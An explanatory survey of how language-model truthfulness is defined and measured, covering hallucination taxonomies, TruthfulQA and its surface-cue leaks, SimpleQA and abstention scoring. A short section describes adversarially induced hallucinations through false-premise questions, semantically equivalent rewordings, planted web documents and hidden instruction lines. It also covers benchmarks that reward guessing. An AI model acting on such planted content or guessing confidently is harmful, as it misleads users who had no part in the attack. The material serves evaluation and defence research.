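# Faithful and factual language models: measuring and improving truthfulness in question answering

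## Truthfulness, factuality and faithfulness in question answering

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text, at first to predict how the text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people use them to look things up. The answers read smoothly whether or not they are right. Researchers call an answer a hallucination when the model presents it as sound but it is false or not supported by the source it should rest on. The term is loosely borrowed from psychology and is still in common use, though some computer scientists dislike it because it suggests a mind that misperceives.

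The question "What is the capital of Australia?" can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. The answer is Canberra, but Sydney is a tempting wrong answer because it is the country's largest city and better known.

### From question to answer

Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into numbers. The network passes these numbers through a stack of processing steps called layers. At the end it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

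pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is", after which the model should give Berlin the highest probability, Bonn a much lower one and Paris an even lower one. For the same prompt about Australia, if Canberra has a logit of 5, Sydney 4 and Melbourne 1, and we ignore every other token, the exponentials are about 148, 55 and 2.7. The probabilities are then about 72% for Canberra, 27% for Sydney and 1% for Melbourne.

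As *Agentic AI* (2024) points out, the model only specifies probabilities for the next token, and a separate procedure, decoding, has to pick one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here Canberra. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same model would answer Sydney about one time in four. Many systems first divide the logits by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of Sydney falls to 12%, and at 2 it rises to 35%. The chosen token is then added to the input, and the model computes probabilities for the next one. An early error can therefore affect the rest of the answer. If the first word is "Sydney", the words that follow are more likely to justify it.

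The model does not look anything up in this procedure. Whatever it can recall about Canberra is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and researchers call this parametric knowledge. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) tested this knowledge by giving models only a question, and called the task closed-book question answering.

The right answer and a tempting wrong one can compete within a single forward pass, so parametric knowledge is not simply present or absent. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested 18 open language models on 62 capitals of countries and US states. For 42 of the capitals, the rival answer was the most populous city, such as Chicago for Illinois, whose capital is Springfield. The researchers applied each model's final scoring step to every intermediate layer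 to see which city scored higher. The big city scored higher throughout in GPT-2, the smallest model, and the capital scored higher throughout in Llama 3.1 405B, the largest. In the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B, the big city led in the middle layers and the capital overtook it later. These three models are examples, but the averages show the same pattern, with mid-sized models switching the most.

Small models can mistake Sydney for Australia's capital. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reproduces the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote when asked which city has the Sydney Opera House. The reasoning describes Sydney as "the capital" and ends by placing the opera house in Petersham.

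### When the document is wrong

An answer is factual if it agrees with the facts of the world, and faithful if it agrees with the source text in the model's input, whether or not that text is true. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) treats the two as independent, so an output can be unfaithful but correct, or false but consistent with its source. The Australia question, with two possible documents, illustrates all four combinations of factual or not and faithful or not.

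| | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Document gives Canberra; model answers Canberra | Document gives Sydney; model answers Sydney |
| **Unfaithful** | Document gives Sydney; model answers Canberra | Document gives Canberra; model answers Sydney |

If the document wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and the model's parametric knowledge favours Canberra, the result is a knowledge conflict, and neither short answer is both factual and faithful to the document. Which failure matters more depends on what the user wanted. Someone cataloguing the errors in an old schoolbook needs the model to report Sydney, while someone filling in a visa form needs Canberra.

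A longer answer can be both faithful and factual, such as "The document gives Sydney, but the capital is Canberra." The answer "According to the document, Sydney" is also truthful, because truthfulness only requires the model to avoid asserting false statements, and this claim about the document is true. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false statements in a marked field of the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B, and measured how often it dropped the attribution. When the ordinary model went along with a false statement, it almost always named the prompt as the source. On simple questions, it gave the falsehood as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. That figure was 86% after the model was trained on documents built around ten thousand other false facts. A test that records only which city appears in the answer can't distinguish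 attributing a falsehood to the prompt from asserting it.

Declining to answer or saying "I don't know" (abstention) is truthful, but it is not factual in any useful sense because it makes no claim about the subject of the question. A model that always abstained would be completely truthful but useless. Many tests score abstention no higher than a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

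An older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, comes from research on summarisation, where there is always a source text. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark the unsupported passages in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by machines and some by BBC journalists. A hallucination was intrinsic if it misrepresented material in the article and extrinsic if it added material that the article did not contain. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. The rest were true, such as one system's mention of the "2016 London mayoral election" when the article never gave the year. These rates apply to systems from 2020 and earlier, but the definitions are still used.

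*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the source gives Canberra as Australia's capital, a summary that names Sydney instead contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that Canberra was founded in 1913 contains an extrinsic one, even though the addition is true.

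Definitions of hallucination differ for closed-book questions, which come with no source text. Ji and colleagues observed that work on question answering mostly treated world knowledge as the source, which made an ordinary factual error an "intrinsic" hallucination. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations too narrow for general-purpose models and divided hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness.

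*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, redefines both terms. An extrinsic hallucination is now output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. An intrinsic one is output that is inconsistent with the input, including content that the input merely fails to support. The remark about 1913, extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' 2022 definition, is intrinsic under this one. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey from later the same year, still uses "extrinsic" in the older sense, so a rate of extrinsic hallucination is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

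The change was meant to separate hallucination from factuality. In Bang and colleagues' example, a model with training data up to September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This is false after the 2024 Paris games, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data. In another example, a document places the 2024 games in Cape Town and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. It belongs in the same cell of the table as answering Canberra when the document says Sydney. The distinction is useful in practice because the two problems have different remedies. Training a model to abstain reduces invention but adds no knowledge, so correcting an outdated fact requires a newer source.

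Bang and colleagues do not count an answer as a hallucination if some part of the training data supports it. If many web pages in that data call Sydney the capital of Australia, then "Sydney" is not a hallucination under HalluLens, although it is an imitative falsehood, a false answer that models learn because people often write it. Outsiders can also seldom inspect the training data. HalluLens draws its questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it, which *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes as "a documented approximation".

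### What hallucination studies have measured

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined how loosely researchers use the word "hallucination". It audited 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty. It also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish the two tasks, but only four said their own work had done so.

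Kim and colleagues would keep the word for confident errors. They sort wrong answers by putting the same question again in other words, with other instructions and other decoding settings:

- If any version brings out the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion. A model that answers Sydney to one phrasing and Canberra to another is a case of this.
- If every version brings a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation.
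- If no version brings out the right answer but at least one draws an "I don't know" or an openly doubtful guess, the label is expressed uncertainty, which does not count as hallucination.

They then re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using closed-book questions and two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations, so most of the mistakes were on questions that the model could get right under some phrasing. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. In that second setting, seven detectors that rely on uncertainty gave a higher mean hallucination score to expressed uncertainty (0.57) than to the two kinds of error that count as hallucination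 on this definition (0.42).

The audit is convincing, but the re-test is less conclusive, partly because scores varied between detectors, with standard deviations of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The labels also apply to questions, whereas a detector scores a single answer. If a model answers "Sydney" to the original wording and says "I don't know" only when a variant invites it to, Kim and colleagues label that question as expressed uncertainty. But the user saw a confident falsehood, so a detector would be right to flag it. Some semantic illusions may also be lucky guesses, since the median question in that group was answered correctly on only 13% to 17% of its rephrasings. These problems still don't justify reporting a single undivided error rate.

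### Hallucinations that someone sets out to cause

Unlike the errors described so far, an adversarially induced hallucination results from an input that somebody designed, or searched for, in order to cause it. An adversary can act in three places.

An adversary can build a false premise into the question, for example by asking in which year Sydney became the capital of Australia. A subtler attack rewords the question without changing its meaning. *SECA* (2025), short for "semantically equivalent and coherent attacks", searches for natural rewordings that raise the probability of a chosen wrong answer. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adapts the search from multiple-choice questions to open-ended output.

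The adversary can also alter the supplied documents, for instance by publishing a page that gives Sydney as Australia's capital and arranging for a search tool to find it. A model that relies on the page is faithful to its source but factually wrong. Finally, the adversary can alter the instructions that set how the model should behave, for instance by adding a line, hidden from the user, that directs the model to give the largest city whenever someone asks for a capital.

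The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong or unfaithful under attack. It excludes errors the model made before the attack, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital. Researchers still have to state whether they are judging correctness or faithfulness, because if a planted document says the capital is Sydney, a model that answers Canberra has resisted the attack but been unfaithful to the document.

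Induced hallucinations differ from what are often called jailbreaks, in which an attacker tries to obtain harmful content that developers have trained the model to withhold, such as working instructions for a weapon. The attacker in a jailbreak usually wants accurate content, whereas the harm from an induced hallucination comes from its being false. The question may be harmless, and the false answer may reach a user who had no part in the attack. Refusing to answer stops a jailbreak, but a model that refuses to name the capital of Australia stays truthful without giving the user the answer they need.

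### Where the methods act

Huang and colleagues, and later Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, group the causes of hallucination and its remedies under data, training and inference, the stage at which the finished model runs. Training methods change the model's weights, for instance by using examples in which the right response to an unanswerable question is "I don't know". Inference methods act at different points. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. Activation steering changes the numbers inside the network while it runs. Decoding methods change how the logits determine the choice of token. Other methods check the finished answer against sources, against further samples from the same model, or with a second model as judge.

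The errors a method can correct depend on what information the model already contains. If the model represents Canberra internally but answers Sydney, changing its internal states or decoding may be enough, but if it has no usable trace of Canberra, the fact has to come from an external source. The re-test by Kim and colleagues is consistent with this. Methods that relied on uncertainty corrected about 30% of semantic illusions and no more than 4% of confabulations. Only the three methods that used external knowledge did clearly better on confabulations, correcting about a fifth of those they flagged.

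## TruthfulQA and tests of popular misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model picks up from its training text, such as the popular claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They built a benchmark to draw out such answers. They contrast these falsehoods with an arithmetic slip by GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, which gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Hardly anyone writes that wrong product, so a model that learns its training text better should stop making the error. But it should give the arthritis answer more often, because people often repeat that claim. Lin and colleagues therefore predicted that larger models would be less truthful on such questions, a pattern they called inverse scaling.

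### Writing the questions

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, superstitions, conspiracies and fiction. The false answers it tests for are not always myths. *DISCO* (2025) gives the example of a question about which company makes the objectively best razor. Models often answer "Gillette", probably because their training data contains the company's advertising.

The three authors wrote all the questions in TruthfulQA, with several true and false reference answers for each and a source for the true ones. They first wrote questions they thought some people would get wrong, asked GPT-3 each one several times, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 "unfiltered" questions without testing them on the model.

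The questions therefore target a weakness rather than sample what people ask, so a model's score does not estimate how often it misleads its users. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) points out that the filtering also puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage against other models.

Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so they count "Libras have friendly personalities" as false. An outside reader, asked to pick the true answer from a pair, disagreed with them on 7 of 100 questions. They reworded 43 questions after their checks. They estimated that, even without those changes, people who had read the instructions would dispute 2% to 6% of the gradings.

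### Scoring truth and informativeness

In TruthfulQA's main test, the model writes a full-sentence answer. A human grader who doesn't know which model wrote it picks one of 13 labels, each with a fixed truth score from 0 to 1. An answer counts as truthful if it scores at least 0.5. For a question about what happens if you smash a mirror, "The mirror will shatter into a million pieces" is mostly true and gets 0.9, while an answer that predicts seven years of bad luck gets 0. "I have no comment" gets 1, because it asserts nothing false.

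A model could get a perfect truth score by declining every question, so graders also score informativeness. On that scale, "I have no comment" gets 0.1 for the mirror question. The most useful figure is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.

Human grading is expensive, so Lin and colleagues trained a smaller version of GPT-3 to grade answers, using about 22,000 labelled examples. They report that this model, GPT-judge, agreed with human graders on 90% to 96% of answers from model families left out of its training. Agreement was lower in some of their full results, such as 80% for answers that GPT-3 wrote in the style of a blog post. GPT-judge tended to misgrade long or qualified answers, which today's chatbots often write.

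There is also a multiple-choice test, which originally involved no choosing. The researchers computed the probability that the model gave to each reference answer separately. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes the two usual scores. MC1 uses a set of options with one true answer, and the model gets the point if that answer has the highest probability. MC2 allows several true answers and measures their share of the total probability:

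MC2 = Σ P(a | q) over true answers / Σ P(a | q) over all answers

Suppose a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and three false ones 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. MC2 is then 0.03/0.10, or 30%. If an MC1 question used the first true answer and the same three false ones, the model would score zero, because the most likely answer, at 0.04, is false.

### The results in 2021

The table gives selected human-graded results from Lin and colleagues, as percentages of answers. UnifiedQA is a family of models that its developers fine-tuned for question answering. The default prompt for GPT-3 consisted of ordinary trivia questions with answers.

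| Model and prompt | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters, default | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion, default | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion, default | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, default | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, "helpful" | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, "harmful" | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |
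| UnifiedQA, 60 million, no prompt | 58.0 | 49.2 | 8.0 |
| Human participant | 94 | 93 | 87 |

The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for the human. The human figure comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions. The comparison somewhat favors the human, who could use the internet, while the models relied only on what they had learned in training.

The helpful prompt describes a Professor Smith who is told to take each question literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The harmful prompt gives sample answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist. Truthfulness varied greatly with the prompt, but most of the helpful prompt's apparent benefit came from making the model more cautious. Compared with the default prompt, it raised the share of truthful answers by almost 38 percentage points, but the share that were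 both truthful and informative by only 3. The smallest UnifiedQA model was about as truthful as the best GPT-3 result, but only 8% of its answers were both truthful and informative.

### Did larger models really do worse?

With the default prompt, GPT-3 became less truthful at each larger size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless, and the largest repeated the superstition that it brings bad luck. GPT-Neo/J, a similar family of models with different training data, answered 43.6% of questions truthfully at 125 million parameters and 26.8% at 6 billion.

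Part of this decline occurred because the small models gave less informative answers. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose slightly, from 14% for the smallest GPT-3 to 18% for the largest. The multiple-choice test is better evidence for inverse scaling because a model can't improve its score by being vague. On that test, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo/J model scored 12 points below the 125-million-parameter one. However, no model did significantly better than random guessing.

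Even a real decline might come from odd syntax in the questions that confuses large models, rather than from the models imitating people. This was a particular concern because Lin and colleagues had filtered many of the questions against GPT-3. They checked for it in three ways.

TruthfulQA also compared model families, and GPT-Neo/J showed the same decline in truthfulness with size, although nobody had filtered the questions against it. On the unfiltered questions, GPT-3's average truth score fell from 0.378 at the smallest size to 0.258 at 6.7 billion parameters, then rose to 0.284 at 175 billion. The filtering thus seems to explain GPT-3's decline from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters, but not the whole decline.

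TruthfulQA also changed one to three words in each question to create matched controls that were ordinary trivia. For example, "Where did fortune cookies originate?" became a question about chocolate chip cookies. GPT-3 wrongly answered China for fortune cookies but correctly answered the United States for chocolate chip cookies. Truthfulness on the controls improved with model size in every model family, so the form of the questions was not the main obstacle.

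Finally, Lin and colleagues reworded the questions without changing their meaning. Scores barely changed, and GPT-3 answered under both wordings that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds. Together, the checks make it unlikely that a quirk of syntax explains the results. The researchers accept that a weakness related to the questions' meaning is harder to rule out.

### How later models changed the trend

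*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies the TruthfulQA result as "unwanted imitation". If so, the remedy is to train models to do something other than imitate, which is roughly what developers did. A later version of the TruthfulQA paper includes results from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human preferences; WebGPT, which could also search the web; DeepMind's Gopher; and a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. All did better than the original GPT-3 on written answers.

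On the multiple-choice test, the largest InstructGPT, Gopher and Anthropic models began to improve with size again, but so slowly that a straight-line extrapolation gave InstructGPT a score of only 48% at 10²⁰ parameters. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice. Anthropic's model without the extra training still showed inverse scaling, which suggests that the training, more than size alone, reversed the trend.

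Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) noted in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that even recent base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction, seem to improve with size. They were less sure that this holds for written answers. Chat models still did substantially better on TruthfulQA than base models with similar scores on general tests, so the later stages of training contribute something beyond knowledge. Inverse scaling on TruthfulQA is therefore a historical finding about models from around 2021.

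Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often two small chat models gave answers on TruthfulQA that were both truthful and informative. With no special method applied, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 61% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76%. The far larger GPT-3 had reached 24% with its best prompt. Sun used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but grading alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

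Other tests of misconceptions give similar results. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025), whose title gives its main finding, draws on a book of 50 myths, such as the idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained. A model that simply repeated popular opinion would endorse these myths about as often as people do.

### Answering without the question

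In the years after TruthfulQA appeared, many researchers used the multiple-choice version because it is easy to score. They also began to show models all the options at once, as the Gopher team had done in 2021. A model that can compare the options may find the right one without knowing the answer.

In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, who posts as TurnTrout, examined 256 of the MC1 questions, on which random guessing would score about 22%. One asks whether water can be turned into wine. The options are a "no", a plain "yes", a "yes" that cites miracles and a "yes" that cites Jesus. Only one option can be correct, and if either religious answer were right, the plain "yes" would be right too, so both religious answers can be ruled out. Another rule is to pick the odd one out, which here is the only "no".

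Both rules failed on only 37 of the 256 questions. Turner calculated that a decision tree, a fixed sequence of such checks, could reach 79.6% by applying both rules and guessing among the remaining options. GPT-4 had scored about 60% at its release. The 79.6% figure is theoretical and based on Turner's own labelling, and Turner notes that a logical flaw in the first rule may make it a slight overestimate. When the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules, still without access to the question, the tree scored 66.6%, three times the score expected from guessing.

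Turner had shown the TruthfulQA team a draft, and Evans and colleagues responded in January 2025 with a new version of the benchmark. The new version gives each question two options: the best correct answer and a hand-picked incorrect one that expresses the misconception and, where possible, matches the correct answer's format and approximate length. It also fixed typos and removed outdated questions, according to *DISCO*.

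Evans and colleagues argued in their reply that earlier results were probably still valid. They reasoned that if models had been using the extra options as clues, capable models should have done better on the old version, yet nearly all did better on the new one. This argument is weaker than it looks, because guessing scores 50% with two options. A model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would get 75% on the new version and about 61% on the old one, so clues could have raised its old score a good deal and still left it below the new one. Evans and colleagues also found that models' scores on the two versions were closely correlated. This is better evidence that the old rankings held, although the same correlation could appear if all the models used the clues to a similar extent.

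### Surface cues in the two-option version

The answer options in the new version also contain clues to which one is correct. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the answer options from half the questions, without the questions. It then picked the right option for 83% of the other half. Some of this accuracy may come from knowledge, since a model can identify "Goldfish have a memory span of three seconds" as a myth without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues also say that a model doesn't necessarily use such shortcuts when it can see the question.

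Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, separated style from knowledge by using a classifier that knows nothing about the world. It had only six features of each answer:

- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how often it hedges, with words such as "probably"
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- how much its vocabulary repeats

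A simple logistic regression model trained on these features correctly labelled 68.9% of the individual answers in the 790 pairs as true or false, where guessing would give 50%. Its AUC, the measure the audit uses to compare datasets, was 0.715. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Negation was the main cue. About a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and the word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern partly reflects meaning, because the correct response to a myth is often "no". But a model that denied every strange-sounding claim would do well on TruthfulQA even if it couldn't tell a myth from a surprising truth.

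The audit found a much larger leak in HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark that researchers often use to test hallucination detectors. Its question-answering part pairs each correct answer with a hallucinated one written by a language model. The correct answers average 2.3 words and the hallucinated ones 11.2. The six features gave an AUC of 0.973, which fell to 0.544 when the researchers removed those related to length and regularity. Turner had earlier found that labelling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5. A detector trained on this data could therefore score very well by learning to measure length. The problem extends to another benchmark, HaluBench, which takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval.

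### A cleaned set of 476 pairs

To reduce the leak in TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most helped the classifier. They gave each pair i a score:

bᵢ = Σ |β_f| · |Δz_{i,f}|

Here β_f is the classifier's weight on feature f, and Δz_{i,f} is the difference in that feature between the pair's true and false answers, measured in standard deviations. The sum includes only the features for which this difference has the same sign as in the dataset as a whole. If true answers generally contain more negations, for example, a pair whose true answer has extra negations gets a higher score. The procedure removes the highest-scoring pair, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUC is no higher than 0.53. It then puts back any pair that doesn't raise the AUC above that limit.

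On the cleaned set, TruthfulQA-476, the classifier labels 52.2% of answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.528. The set ranked 14 open models in nearly the same order as the full set did, with a rank correlation of 0.915. For random subsets of the same size, the correlation with the full set averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915. Surface cues therefore don't seem to have determined how these models ranked, though the models were fairly small and some were as old as GPT-2.

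The cleaning also changed the mix of subjects. Only 6 of 22 pairs on superstitions and 1 of 10 on politics remained, compared with 19 of 23 on people with easily confused names. The cleaned set is less about myths than the original, so a model's absolute scores on the two sets may differ for reasons unrelated to style.

The cues matter more when researchers train on the benchmark. Namjoo and colleagues trained true-or-false classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, using either the full benchmark or the cleaned set. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answer opened with a negation and the true one was a short, plain assertion. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier trained on the full benchmark chose correctly only 26.7% of the time, far worse than guessing, while the one trained on the cleaned set did so 45.0% of the time.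 Training on the cleaned set significantly improved accuracy for five of the nine models. The reversed pairs are contrived, and some of the false answers read very oddly, but a change in style should not push a classifier that detects truth below chance.

### What a gain on TruthfulQA can show

Many methods that alter decoding or a model's internal activations were first reported to work because they raised TruthfulQA scores. The meaning of such a gain depends on the version of the test and on who graded it. Sun had several judges grade the same method's answers to 100 of the questions. Llama-3.3-70B passed 59% of the unmodified answers with one grading prompt and 83% with a more detailed one, while a larger Qwen model passed 70%. (In the paper's text, Sun puts the effect of the grading prompt at only 7 points, which doesn't match these figures.) Sun calculated that even with all 817 questions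 and a fixed judge, a comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 4.8 points or more, so a reported gain of two points is very weak evidence.

Letting a model learn from the benchmark can also inflate its score. Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark for models that had not seen any of its questions as examples, and warned that including examples would probably overstate truthfulness. Turner reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 95.5% on the old multiple-choice version with 256 examples in its prompt. Some of that score may come from learning that the dull answer is usually right. The questions have also been public since 2021, so recent models may have seen them in training.

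One model may outscore another on TruthfulQA simply because it knows more. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability, with a correlation of about 0.81 for TruthfulQA's MC1 task. Evans and colleagues respond that a good score requires both knowledge and a tendency to state the truth over the popular belief. If every developer has trained that tendency into its models, most of the remaining differences in score will come from knowledge.

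Comparing a single model before and after a method is applied avoids this problem when the method leaves the weights unchanged and supplies no outside information. Because such a method can't add knowledge, any real gain must come from a change in how the model uses what it already has. The model may still just be refusing more often or saying "no" by habit. Researchers can check for refusals with the combined score for truth and informativeness, and for the habit with questions that have a surprising but true answer.

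A gain that passes these checks is good evidence that a model repeats fewer popular misconceptions in short answers. Lin and colleagues caution that it doesn't show the model will be truthful in a specialised field, in a long article or in an extended conversation with someone trying to mislead it. Such a gain is also weak evidence of accuracy on obscure facts, such as a minor chemist's date of birth, where there is no popular error to imitate and a model that lacks the answer has to guess or abstain.

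## Short factual questions and the option to abstain

A question about a minor chemist's date of birth tests whether a model can answer correctly and, if it can't, whether it abstains. Early tests measured only the first. TriviaQA (2017) took its questions from quiz websites, and Natural Questions (2019) used queries people had typed into Google. Both came with documents that contained the answers, because they were designed to test reading. The 2020 study that introduced closed-book question answering removed the documents and checked whether the model's answer matched the reference, so "I don't know" scored zero, the same as a wrong date.

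SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, and its grader has a separate category for questions the model did not attempt. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists the faults in SimpleQA that its researchers set out to correct with SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question version. Some reference answers were wrong or unreliable, some topics were over-represented, and some questions were redundant. A wrong reference answer is particularly harmful in a test like this, because the grader then marks correct answers as wrong.

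OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's small models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, is ahead by two points on accuracy, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

### Why training leaves errors on rare facts

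In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain where such errors come from and why later training has not removed them. They prove that a base model will produce some errors even if its training text contains none.

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the training distribution and half random, plausible errors. Any language model can sort this pile: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is:

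error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements really occur.

Because the pile is half true and half false, twice the sorting error equals the share of errors accepted plus the share of true statements rejected. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share accepted can't exceed the total probability the model assigns to those errors. Of the probability that the rejected true statements should have had, they can have at most |V|/|E|, miscalibration can account for δ, and the rest falls on other errors. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is only 2/364, because there are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates.

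Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small in a base model, because otherwise training could improve the model's predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large, and it would be useless at predicting text. The result therefore applies to well-calibrated base models and doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. The researchers point out that a program never hallucinates if it uses only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

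Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of examples that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the probability that the next example will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and large models seldom get it wrong.

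The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears only once. With s at 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the bound for birthdays is about 18%. With one million examples it drops to about 8%, so the simple "at least 20%" is a good approximation only for very large training sets. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already linked hallucination to facts seen once, but its analysis did not include prompts or abstention.

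### When a guess pays

Developers could prevent these errors by teaching a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining has none. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale, but its instructions may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

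Penalising wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, and the model's chance of being right is c. The expected score of answering is:

c − k(1 − c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining scores zero, a model with probability c of being right has a positive expected score from answering only if c > k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any guess that might be right raises the expected score. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, and a penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%. The American SAT exam used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, which set the threshold at 20%, the same as the chance of being right with a random guess.

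Rearranging the formula gives the penalty k = t/(1 − t) for any threshold t that a test's designers want. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question. A single model can then do best at every threshold by abstaining more often when the penalty is higher. If the penalty is hidden, the developer has to choose one level of caution without knowing whether it suits the test.

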